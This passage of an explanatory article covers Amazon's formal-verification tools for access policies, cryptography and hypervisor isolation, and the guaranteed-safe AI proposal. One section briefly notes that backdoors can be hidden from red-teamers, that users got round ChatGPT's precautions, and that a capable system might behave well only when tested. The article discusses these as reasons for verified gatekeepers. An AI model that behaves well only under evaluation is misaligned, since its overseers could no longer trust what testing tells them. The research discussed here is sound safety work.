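# Amazon's automated reasoning group and guaranteed-safe AI

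## What a formal proof guarantees and what guaranteed-safe AI asks for

Automated reasoning is the use of algorithms to find or check proofs in mathematical logic. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has had an automated reasoning group for more than a decade. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI*, Werner Vogels (2026) credits the group, led by the computer scientist Byron Cook, with proofs about three central parts of AWS: the engine that controls who may use which resource, the cryptographic code, and the virtualization layer, which runs many customers' systems on shared machines. Since December 2024, AWS has also offered customers a tool that checks a chatbot's answers against rules in formal logic. Amazon also trains its own large AI models, called Nova.

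Guaranteed-safe AI is a proposal for AI systems with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper has seventeen authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who are all well known for their warnings about advanced AI.

Amazon both developed large AI models and employed a large group of people who prove things about software. Cook talks in terms similar to those used for provably safe AI. He told Vogels that the definition of good and bad behaviour is a specification, and that once you have one, automated reasoning tools can prove or disprove that a system meets it. But similar terms can describe very different proofs, so whether Amazon was working on provably safe AI depends partly on what a proof about software can establish.

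### Testing and proof

For example, a three-line rule might control access to a shared file. Each user has an ID number and a team number, and the file has an owner and a team number.

1. Allow the user if the user is the owner.
2. Allow the user if the user's team number equals the file's team number.
3. Otherwise, deny.

The rule is meant to keep strangers out. An engineer tests it and finds that the owner and a colleague from the file's team get in, while someone from another team does not, as intended. But the rule takes four numbers as input, and if each is 64 bits long, there are 2<sup>256</sup> combinations, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros. No test suite will cover a noticeable fraction of them. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* argues that, for software in general, a finite set of tests cannot separate correct code from code that is merely plausible.

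Formal verification replaces the sample with an argument about every case at once. It needs a specification, meaning a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and "keep strangers out" is not precise yet. Suppose that real teams have numbers from 1 upwards and that 0 stands for "no team". A stranger is then anyone who is not the owner and who either has no team or has a different team from the file's. Write *u* for the user, *o* for the owner, *t* for the user's team and *f* for the file's team. A stranger gets in exactly when all of this is true:

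$$(u = o \;\lor\; t = f)\;\land\; u \neq o \;\land\; (t = 0 \;\lor\; t \neq f)$$

The first bracket is true when the rule allows the user, and the rest is true when the user is a stranger. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints like these can all be true at once. These can, and a solver might return *u* = 7, *o* = 3, *t* = 0, *f* = 0. The file has no team, a case the engineer never tried. User 7 has no team either, so the two zeros match and line 2 opens the file to a stranger.

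The repair is to make line 2 demand that the team number is not zero. The formula becomes:

$$(u = o \;\lor\; (t = f \land t \neq 0))\;\land\; u \neq o \;\land\; (t = 0 \;\lor\; t \neq f)$$

Since the user is not the owner, the only remaining way to get access requires *t* = *f* and *t* ≠ 0. The last bracket requires *t* = 0 or *t* ≠ *f*. No values satisfy both conditions, so the solver reports that no solution exists, and that report is the proof. It holds for all 2<sup>256</sup> inputs.

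This depends on the solver being sound. A checker is sound if everything it declares valid is valid, so a sound solver never reports "no solution" when there is one. But a sound solver sometimes gives up without an answer. As Cook reminded Vogels, the underlying problem is at best NP-complete (no known method solves every large case quickly) and at worst undecidable (no method can solve every case).

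Every proof is also relative to a specification. If the engineer had defined a stranger as anyone who is not the owner and whose team number differs from the file's, which sounds reasonable, the solver would have certified the faulty rule. The proof would have been valid, but user 7 would still have got in. Every proof is relative to a model as well, meaning a mathematical description of the real system. The model here consists of four numbers and three lines, and it leaves out stolen passwords and clerks who type the wrong team into the staff database.

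A recent case shows both gaps in real software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes running a formally verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, on masses of automatically generated inputs. The proofs were in Lean, a popular proof checker. Over 105 million runs, the application code had no memory errors, according to results quoted on the blog jmason.ie (2026). The testing did find two bugs, both outside the proofs. One let an attacker stall or crash the program, which no specification had forbidden. The other was a memory error in the C++ runtime, which Lean programs need to run and which the proofs assume is correct. A commenter on bumbledraven's Hacker News thread about the post (2026) called the title odd because the testing had found no errors in the proved code. The commenter has a point, but a crash matters to users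 even when its cause lies outside the proof.

Verified code can go wrong because of a bug in the proof checker itself. The newsletter Computer Things lists this cause for completeness, but calls it far rarer than every other, such as a proven property that doesn't cover the bug.

The other limit has been the labour that proofs require. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on formal verification, writes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that the proof of seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. That is some 340 lines per person per year. The labour goes into finding a proof, since checking a finished one is mechanical and takes little effort. AI has started to change this. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than twelve thousand specifications on which off-the-shelf models produced verified code for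 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third.

### The 2024 proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same contrast between testing and proof to AI. Red-teamers attack a model to find its faults, but they can miss serious ones. A malicious developer can plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got round its precautions within a day of release. A sufficiently capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing can support numerical estimates of risk. For example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles. But the estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they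 are used to the car.

Definition 3.1 of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" describes a guaranteed-safe AI system as one in which three components together produce a quantitative safety guarantee. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The definition also sets a criterion for each component.

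The specification must encode societal risk criteria, ideally determined through collective deliberation. A bank can write flawless logical rules for its own chatbot and still fall short of this standard, because it chose the rules itself and for its own purposes.

The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee. A formal proof for all inputs is the clearest case, but the definition also allows a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing time increases.

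The world model must cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification. Where feasible, it should overestimate them so that its errors are on the safe side. This is the most demanding of the three requirements, and a calculation in the paper shows why the model's accuracy matters. Suppose a verifier proves a system safe over *n* steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, even though the proof is equally valid in both cases.

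An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can carry its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model merely makes explicit. Both replies are fair, but neither shows that anyone can build a good enough model. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible, but an accurate model inside a machine is of little use to a human auditor. They concede that where people are part of the system, a more accurate model may be harder to interpret. To address this, they propose letting the model include a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for each.

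### Three scales of strength

The paper grades each component by how much safety it would give if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc testing |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, with tests against human-made ones | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
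| 3 | Causal models that human experts audit in full | Hand-written, for limited properties | Tests from templates with random variation |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify physical laws | Logic at the top, neural components for some concepts | Automated attacks on inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that AI writes and humans audit | Automated attacks that also use internal states |
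| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input, given unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same search, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what a finite run has left uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, including proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for humans to read and check |

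Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, according to the paper, because people need to understand only the program that checks the proof, which can be a few hundred lines long.

On the specification scale, the step from level 2 to level 3 matters most for a company like Amazon. At level 2, someone writes a policy in English and a language model judges whether an answer complies. At level 3, someone has translated the policy into logic, for a limited set of properties, so a solver can check compliance instead. This is much more rigorous, but it puts a large new burden on whoever translates the policy.

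Levels 0 and 5 of the world-model scale both lack a world model, but for very different reasons. At level 0 nobody has written the assumptions down, while at level 5 the specification holds whatever happens in the world. The proof about the shared file comes close to level 5 because it covers every possible user. It would also score 9 for verification and 3 for specification. The proof has nothing to do with AI, so software can score highly on these scales without being an AI system.

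### Outputs, outcomes and black boxes

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs. People usually want to verify relations between inputs and *outcomes*. The file rule provably denies every stranger's request, but a stranger could still read the file if a colleague printed it and left the copy on a train.

The difference matters more with AI agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools. Suppose an agent makes payments for a bank's customers, and a rule blocks any transfer above £1,000 unless a human approves it. A solver can show that no larger transfer goes through without approval, but a fraudster who has fooled the agent can still have it send £900 forty times. The bank could prevent this with a better rule, such as a cap on the daily total, which would still only concern the agent's outputs.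 Other harms are harder to rule out this way. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who takes it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model.

They also see value in the simpler kind of proof. Their list of "low-hanging fruit" includes machines that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials, and DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens. They expect such tasks, which need no complex specification or world model, to be useful soon and to encourage further work. AWS's proofs about who may use which resource closely resemble the first example.

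The proposal also doesn't depend on how the AI was produced. If the verifier can use the world model to establish that the AI *or its output* satisfies the specification, the guarantee holds even if the AI is uninterpretable. In one of the paper's worked examples, a large language model translates a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to be free of certain classes of security flaw. The world model consists only of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. A verifier then examines the finished translation, and nobody needs to know how the language model produced it.

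This approach can provide guarantees without proving anything about the neural network itself, so it avoids the usual doubt about whether such proofs are possible for large networks. A company could use it with conventional tools and without changing how it trains its models. The guarantee is narrower, however, because it covers only one translation, and each new translation needs its own check. It also no longer holds once an output can be used without passing through the verifier.

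### The proposal in 2025 and 2026

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of AI safety research priorities from a meeting of more than a hundred participants, says that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions, but that current methods cannot provide strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described quantitative and formal methods as neither common nor practical for such systems. It described as promising the use of a non-agentic AI as a guardrail, which would estimate the probability that an agent's next action breaks a safety specification and block the action if necessary. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who helped write the 2024 proposal, sat on the committees behind both documents.

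The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme launched by David Dalrymple that uses the same three components. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the theory teams' task as designing languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. A certificate shows that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification. The original plan, from early 2024, was more ambitious. Its aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper".

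ARIA dropped that plan because AI was advancing so quickly. Dalrymple wrote in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency had cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised machine learning because general models would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moved the £18 million for that work into open-source tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judged a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before, and the programme turned to the resilience of society instead. Another reason for the change, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, was that developers had made high-risk, dual-use AI openly available, which the planners had supposed might not happen.

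As of December 2026, Ammann directs the programme, Dalrymple advises it, and its applications arm concentrates on cybersecurity. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. In most of this work, AI helps to find proofs about ordinary software or hardware. ARIA started from AI safety, but this work is close to what AWS had already been doing for ten years.

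### Three questions to put to a proof

According to Ammann's thesis, as machines take over the search for proofs, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Anyone who hears that a company has "proved" something about an AI product can therefore learn a lot by asking three questions.

The system a proof covers could be a language model, a single answer from one, the gate that an agent's actions pass through, or software with no AI in it. Only the first would be a guarantee about the model itself, but the 2024 definition also allows guarantees about answers and gates.

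Dalrymple and colleagues want society to have a say in the specification. In practice, an AWS engineer, a customer, or a language model translating the customer's documents may write it. Cook told Vogels that groups struggle to agree on rules and how to interpret them, and that Amazon itself ran into this problem when it tried to define exactly what AWS's own access policies mean.

A proof's guarantee depends on its assumptions. The zlib proof relied on a C++ runtime that had a memory bug. A proof about an AI agent may assume that every action goes through the gate and that the facts used to decide whether to allow an action are true.

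## Proofs about Amazon's cloud: access policies, cryptography and isolation

AWS customers write access policies to control who may use their data. A policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies some users certain actions, such as reading a file. A statement may apply only under a condition, such as the request coming from a particular network address. AWS refuses a request unless at least one statement allows it and none denies it. These rules are simple, but the statements in a long policy can interact in ways that its author misses.

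*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) presents Zelkova, AWS's tool for analysing access policies. Zelkova turns a policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. SMT solvers then search for an allowed request that breaks a rule.

### Comparing two policies

The basic operation is a comparison. Backes and colleagues illustrate it with the files of a university course, cs240. Policy P has two statements:

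1. Allow students to read Exam.pdf.
2. Allow teaching assistants to read Exam.pdf and Answer.pdf.

Policy Q also has two:

1. Allow anyone to read any file in the cs240 folder.
2. Deny students access to Answer.pdf.

Write *p* for whoever makes the request and *r* for the file. Both policies concern only reading, so the formulas can leave out the action:

$$P:\quad (p = \text{student} \land r = \text{Exam}) \;\lor\; (p = \text{assistant} \land (r = \text{Exam} \lor r = \text{Answer}))$$

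$$Q:\quad (r \text{ is in cs240}) \;\land\; \lnot\,(p = \text{student} \land r = \text{Answer})$$

Every policy gets a formula of this shape, in which some allow statement must hold and no deny statement may hold.

To find out whether P allows anything that Q doesn't, Zelkova looks for a solution to *P* ∧ ¬*Q*. Q denies a request only if the file is outside the folder or a student requests the answers. P never allows either, so there is no solution, and P is no more permissive than Q. The reverse check, *Q* ∧ ¬*P*, has many solutions. One is a request to read ClassRoster.pdf from someone with no connection to the university. Whoever wrote Q blocked students from the answer sheet but otherwise opened the whole folder to everyone.

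An administrator can use the same comparison to enforce a security rule by writing the rule as a policy. Suppose the university wants people to read these files only from its own network. The administrator writes a boundary policy that allows reading from that network and allows every other action from anywhere. If a department's policy is no more permissive than the boundary, nobody outside the network can read the files. Customers write the specification in the language they already use for their policies, so they needn't learn another.

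Before Zelkova, some customers checked policies with scripts that looked for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard in the list of permitted users. Backes and colleagues use two message-queue policies to show why this is unreliable. The first lets any user send messages to the queue if they come from one particular source. The second adds the prefix `ForAllValues` to that condition, so the source is checked only if the request names one. Anyone can therefore send messages to the queue with a request that names no source. Both policies contain the same wildcard, so a script that looks for wildcards would treat them alike.

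### Solvers and scale

Wildcards in names and addresses cause most of the difficulty for the solvers. The pattern `ab*bc` matches any text that starts with "ab" and ends with "bc", except "abc", where the two parts would have to share the "b". Zelkova adds that exception to the formula. With such patterns, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as NP-complete problems and probably harder. Real policies are usually much easier than the worst case. In a sample of a million questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds.

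One of the remaining cases is whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. A person can quickly see that none does, but neither of the two general solvers AWS used, Z3 and CVC4, could answer. AWS therefore built Z3Automata, an extension of Z3 that specialises in patterns. Zelkova runs all three solvers at once and takes the first answer. In two million sampled checks, Z3 was the fastest about 96% of the time. Z3Automata was the fastest only 525 times, but often in cases where the other two would never have finished. If every solver runs out of time, or the policy contains something Zelkova can't translate, Zelkova returns "unknown".

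In 2018 other AWS services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. An invited paper by Rungta (2022) is titled *A Billion SMT Queries a Day*. According to Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, the solver cvc5, the successor to CVC4, alone now handles about a billion calls a day. Those calls come from AWS's access-policy tools, the checks on chatbot answers, and Kiro, Amazon's programming tool. The 2018 figure counts questions to Zelkova, while the later ones count solver calls. One question can cause several solver calls, so the growth is probably smaller than it looks.

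Changes to a solver are risky at this scale. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who works on cvc5 and for Amazon, told Amazon Science that a change typically improves the solver 80% of the time and makes it worse the other 20%. A solver that becomes slower on some formulas is still sound, but a customer may get "unknown" where they used to get an answer.

AWS applies similar methods to networks, since an attacker needs a route to the data as well as permission. *Reachability analysis for AWS based networks*, another paper with Backes as first author, describes Tiros, a tool that encodes a customer's virtual network in logic and checks whether it meets security requirements. Companies that handle card payments, for example, have to show auditors that their network design complies with the industry's data security standard. When a connection that should work doesn't, customers can use the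 VPC Reachability Analyzer. *Debugging network reachability with blocked paths* explains how it finds where the path stops. Amazon also checks networks already in operation. In *Using mathematics to validate network configurations*, Dacosta (2026) describes an analysis that reduces the risk of sensitive data leaking from one partition of a network to another.

### Getting customers to say what they want

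Even with a perfect solver, a customer has to know what to check. *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020), a talk about bringing the technology to market, lists "getting users to specify correctness" among the difficulties. AWS found two ways to make this easier.

AWS wrote one specification for all customers of S3 Block Public Access, a setting that stops them from accidentally making their files in S3, AWS's storage service, public. A customer turns it on with one click and supplies no further information, so AWS had to define "public" itself, precisely enough for Zelkova to check. D'Antoni (2024) explains in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* that a reasonable policy names a limited number of trusted parties, such as particular accounts, networks or users. AWS treats a policy as public if it grants any access beyond that small set. Policy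 Q is public because it admits everyone. Network addresses are harder to classify. An ordinary office network may have 65,536 addresses, and if each counts as a separate trusted party, a sensible policy can look public.

The other approach was to let the tool propose specifications. IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS built on Zelkova, summarises a policy as a short list of statements about who can reach what, and the customer then marks which ones are intended. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes this as the inverse of ordinary verification, in which people write down the properties they want, run the checks and then find out why some fail. For policy Q, the summary would include the finding that anyone can read the folder, which an administrator can see is wrong without knowing formal logic. The method depends on the customer reading the findings, though, since an administrator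 who approves them all unread will also approve any access that is insecure.

### Replacing the program that enforces the policies

Zelkova analyses policies, and a separate program, the authorization engine, enforces them. The engine decides more than a billion requests a second for over 200 AWS services. If it treated a policy differently from Zelkova's formula, a valid proof about the policy would give the customer false confidence.

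The original engine was a Java program about ten years old, and its engineers had become reluctant to change it because any mistake could affect many customers. In 2019 AWS decided to replace it with a verified one. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe the project in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2025). They first considered proving the Java code correct, but the verification tools of the time couldn't handle the way it managed errors and memory. So they wrote a new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer writes the code and its specification together, and the verifier uses SMT solvers to prove that the code meets the specification.

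The wildcard matcher shows how this works. Its specification is easy to read and only a few lines long. When the next symbol in the pattern is a star, the text matches if it matches the rest of the pattern after the star, or if it matches the pattern with the star kept once the text's first character is dropped. A program that tries both options at every step can take exponential time, so the real code uses a loop whose running time grows only with the square of the input's length. Dafny proved that the two give the same answer for every pattern and every text. Half of the matcher's 220 lines exist only to guide the verifier.

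The whole engine has 2,751 lines of implementation, which needed about 13,000 lines of specifications, proofs and descriptions of the Java libraries. The team also proved 52 general properties of the specification, including that a deny always overrides an allow. The project took four years, and the paper has 38 authors. The team spent about a third of the effort on specification, code and proofs, a third on a compiler from Dafny to Java, and the rest on testing.

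The team tested the new engine this much, despite having a proof, because no document described exactly what the old engine did. They had to reconstruct its specification from the code and the manuals, and the proof couldn't show whether they had done so correctly. Early tests on generated policies and requests turned up 13 differences between the two engines. Throughout 2023, the new engine ran in the background on real requests while the old one still made the decisions. This exposed seven more differences, all caused by faults in the specification rather than in the proofs or tools. In one case, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to keep the proofs simple, reasoning that policy changes take seconds to spread through the cloud. The old engine did use milliseconds, and this occasionally changed the decision.

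The eighth version matched the old engine on 10<sup>15</sup> requests, about twelve days' worth at a billion a second, and AWS put it into service in early 2024. The trial on live requests caught seven unintended changes in behaviour that would otherwise have gone into service despite the engine's valid proof.

The proofs were also hard to maintain. A harmless change elsewhere in the code, or a new version of a tool, could make the solver fail on a proof that had previously worked. Most changes broke at least one proof, and repairs delayed deployment by up to 14 days. The team made the proofs sturdier by spelling out more steps, which lengthened the proofs in the text-handling module from 300 lines to 1,100. This reduced the number of fragile proof steps in the project from 41 to 4.

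The guarantee also depends on an unverified compiler from Dafny to Java, which AWS wrote because the standard one produced slow, barely readable code. Random testing found several bugs in the new compiler, which the team fixed. Reviewers could also read the resulting 3,303 lines of Java, which look much like the Dafny original. For Cedar, a newer policy language, AWS developers instead wrote the program by hand and tested it against a verified specification.

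### Why verified code often ran faster

The new engine takes about 65% less time per decision than the old one. On four of the busiest services, 95% of its decisions take less time than the old engine's median decision. Some of the speedup came from building the new engine from scratch. The team found further optimizations during the background trial, such as not copying data that would not be changed. They proved that the code still met the specification after each optimization, and none of these changes caused a difference in behaviour.

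In cryptography the gain can be larger. Low-level cryptographic code runs constantly, so engineers want it to be as fast as possible. But an optimization that gives a wrong result for one input in a trillion could be a serious security hole, and tests would almost certainly miss it. John Harrison of AWS verified optimized code for digital signatures on Amazon's Graviton2 processor using HOL Light, a proof assistant he had developed. A proof assistant is a program in which people construct proofs interactively, with some automatic help, while a small core checks every step. According to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*, Harrison's work made signatures up to 94% faster.

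AWS keeps verified routines of this kind in s2n-bignum, part of its s2n family of cryptographic libraries. In 2026 AWS added AES-XTS, a method for encrypting stored data so that someone who steals a disk can't read it. Amazon Science's *Formally verified AES-XTS* reports that engineers first simplified the hand-written machine-level code, which made it possible to optimize the code automatically and to prove it correct.

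Cryptography is well suited to proof because a published standard usually defines what the code must compute, so nobody has to reconstruct a specification as the authorization team did. But a proof about machine-level code relies on a model of how the processor executes each instruction. Code can also compute the right signature and still reveal the secret key through how long it takes to run, and ruling that out requires a separate argument.

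Proof can make a program faster indirectly, by letting engineers use optimizations that they would otherwise consider too dangerous. AWS's figures compare new, verified code with older, unverified code. An equally thorough rewrite without proofs might have achieved part of the gain, but its engineers would have had much less reason to trust it.

### Keeping customers' virtual machines apart

AWS rents out virtual machines, which behave like separate computers although several customers' machines may run on one server. A program called the hypervisor keeps them apart, and a fault in it could let one customer read another's data. AWS's Nitro Hypervisor also starts machines, moves them between servers and manages devices, so it is a large program. Its developers hadn't designed it for verification.

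AWS therefore moved the code that enforces isolation out of the hypervisor and into a small program beneath it, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it has to go through the engine for any operation that touches a customer's memory or processor state, and the engine checks every request. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the idea goes back to the "separation kernel" that John Rushby described in 1981. AWS announced the engine in December 2025 and released it in June 2026 on servers with its Graviton5 processor, where it is always on.

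Amazon wrote the engine in a restricted form of the programming language Rust, leaving out features that complicate proofs. The specification for each operation states what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. For example, if a virtual processor sends a request to turn itself on, it must already be on, so the engine has to return an "already on" error and leave everything else unchanged. The proofs also establish that each verified operation finishes, doesn't crash and never accesses memory it shouldn't.

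Correct operations don't automatically keep secrets, because a correct implementation of a leaky design still leaks. The proof of confidentiality therefore uses a property called noninterference. Imagine two machines that each have a public register, which an observer can see, and a private one. The public registers of both machines hold 0, while the private ones hold 0 and 1, so the observer can't tell the machines apart. Now both run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register holds 1. Afterwards one public register reads 0 and the other reads 1, and the observer has learned the secret. Noninterference forbids any such step. If ~ means "looks the same to the observer", then for all states *s* and *t*:

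$$s \sim t \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{step}(s) \sim \mathrm{step}(t)$$

The real theorem makes exceptions for information that a virtual machine is permitted to release, and the list of these exceptions is an important part of the specification. A matching integrity theorem shows that operations on one customer's machine can't alter another's private data.

The main proofs are in Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant. The models and proofs totaled about 260,000 lines in the group's announcement to other researchers (Mulligan, 2025) and 330,000 by June 2026. When the proof was about 250,000 lines long, an ordinary laptop could rerun it in half an hour.

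Isabelle didn't cover the engine's locks, which stop two processor cores from changing the same data at once and are notoriously hard to get right. The group verified them with two other tools, Iris and Verus. *Verus*, by Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, introduced the second tool, which uses SMT solvers and lets programmers write specifications and proofs in Rust itself. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes its use on key components of the engine. Verification with Verus still takes a lot of work. In the case studies in *Verus: A Practical Foundation for Systems Verification*, 6,100 lines of code needed 31,000 lines of proof, about the same five-to-one ratio as for the authorization engine.

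The engineers also ran Kani, a more automatic checker for Rust, in their routine testing. *Kani* (Zech, 2026) reports that the tool found six previously unknown bugs in industrial projects and runs over 16,000 checks on each change to Rust's standard library.

AWS calls the result the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud. The word "commercial" matters because Columbia Engineering (2021) had already described SeKVM, a verified hypervisor from its researchers, as the first formally verified system for cloud computing. In announcing the engine, Mulligan lists SeKVM among the projects that inspired it.

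The proofs don't yet cover the whole engine either. The December 2025 announcement said the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". A 2026 conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues was more exact, listing the main calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls and some of the fault-handling code as covered. Proofs for managing attached devices and for the virtual interrupt controller, which signals a machine when an event needs handling, were still to come. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* likewise limits the guarantee to events "covered by the verification".

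Saidi also lists the correctness of the Rust compiler and the hardware among the assumptions. Hardware has leaked information in the past, since a program can sometimes infer what its neighbour is doing from tiny delays in a cache they share. A noninterference proof can rule out such a leak only if its model of the machine includes the cache and its timing. AWS also defends against these leaks separately. According to its *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, different customers' machines never share the caches closest to the processor cores or run on the same core at once.

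### What made these proofs possible

These proofs succeeded partly because AWS chose or built systems that were suited to proof. Its policy language has no loops and no arithmetic. The authorization team moved to Dafny when Java turned out to be too complicated, and the isolation team separated a small program from a large one and gave up some features of Rust. AWS owned each system and could redesign it until a proof was feasible. Developers of large language models don't have that option in the same way, because nobody knows how to rewrite a trained neural network as a short program with the same abilities.

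The systems are also closed. An access request has a limited set of fields, and a virtual machine can affect its neighbours only through the memory, processors and devices they share. So what guaranteed-safe AI calls the world model can describe some software and a processor, and needn't predict how people will behave. Dalrymple and colleagues give the isolation of tenants in a data centre as one of their examples, and the Nitro Isolation Engine comes very close to it.

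Engineers could also specify what they wanted. They could write a limit on access as another policy, copy the old engine's behaviour or follow a cryptographic standard. For isolation, they could use noninterference, already a standard idea in computer security. They often had something to check their specifications against, such as the old engine's decisions on live requests. There is no similar reference for checking whether an AI system's advice is harmless.

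The three questions have fairly clear answers for this work:

| | What the proof covers | Who wrote the specification | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelkova | One policy, for all possible requests | AWS for built-in checks, customers for their own rules | The authorization engine interprets policies as Zelkova does |
| s2n-bignum | The results of individual cryptographic routines | AWS, largely from published standards | The processor follows the model of its instructions |
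| Authorization engine | The Dafny code, for all policies and requests | AWS, from the old engine's behaviour | The compiler and the models of Java's libraries are correct |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | The core operations on virtual machines | AWS | The Rust compiler and the hardware are correct |

AWS wrote most of the specifications itself, without the public deliberation that the 2024 proposal describes as ideal. That matters less here than it would for a powerful AI system, since hardly anyone disputes that strangers shouldn't have access to other people's files. Customers may still want to check whether AWS specified isolation correctly, and a proof they can't read doesn't help them do that. When AWS released the Isolation Engine, Saidi wrote that the company planned to let third parties review the engine's source code and proofs.

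None of these systems contains any AI. Policies and programs are written in formal languages with a fixed meaning, so a tool can turn them into logic by following rules. A chatbot answers in ordinary English, so a person or a language model has to translate the answer into logic before a solver can check it.

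## How Automated Reasoning checks test a generated answer

Language models sometimes invent plausible but false answers, which is a serious problem for a company whose chatbot explains rules to customers or staff. AWS offers language models through Amazon Bedrock, and its customers can add filters called Bedrock Guardrails. Most of these filters detect unwanted content, such as forbidden topics or personal data. Automated Reasoning checks instead compare the model's answer with the customer's own rules, written in logic.

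AWS opened a preview of Automated Reasoning checks on 3 December 2024. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) described the sets of rules as specifications that experts in fields such as human resources could build themselves. AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* demonstrated the checks with an imaginary airline that accepts corrections to a misspelled name only by email, within 24 hours of purchase. In the example, a passenger at the airport asks to correct a name in person and is told that passengers can change names at any time. The check marked this answer as invalid, showed which rule it broke and suggested that the passenger would have to send the request by email.

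AWS made the checks generally available on 6 August 2025 in six American and European regions, advertising accuracy of up to 99% (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). On 23 June 2026, it added tools that propose repairs to faulty rules (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). Customers had found it hard to specify what they wanted, as they had with AWS's earlier proof tools.

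The product works in two stages. The first turns a document into an Automated Reasoning policy, a set of variables and logical rules, and a person reviews the policy before it is used. The second runs on every answer. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Byron Cook, describes the research behind this design.

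### From a handbook to a policy

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to answer questions about parental leave. Someone uploads the staff handbook, and language models split it into separate statements, translate each into logic and combine the results. This works best when every sentence states a condition and an outcome. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* gives a good example, a rule that grants full-time staff parental leave after 12 months of unbroken service. A promise to handle refunds case by case is a bad example because it contains no condition a solver could test.

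The leave rule needs three variables:

- `isFullTime`, which is true or false
- `tenureMonths`, a whole number
- `eligible`, which is true or false

A variable can also be a decimal number or one value from a fixed list, such as the type of leave. Each variable has an English description, which language models will later use to match an employee's words to the variable. If the description of `tenureMonths` is just "how long the employee has worked", a model may translate "2 years" as 2. A better description includes an instruction to convert years to months, other phrases for length of service, and the value for a new employee, which is 0.

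The rules use SMT-LIB, a standard notation for SMT solvers that puts each operator before the things it applies to. The leave rule might become:

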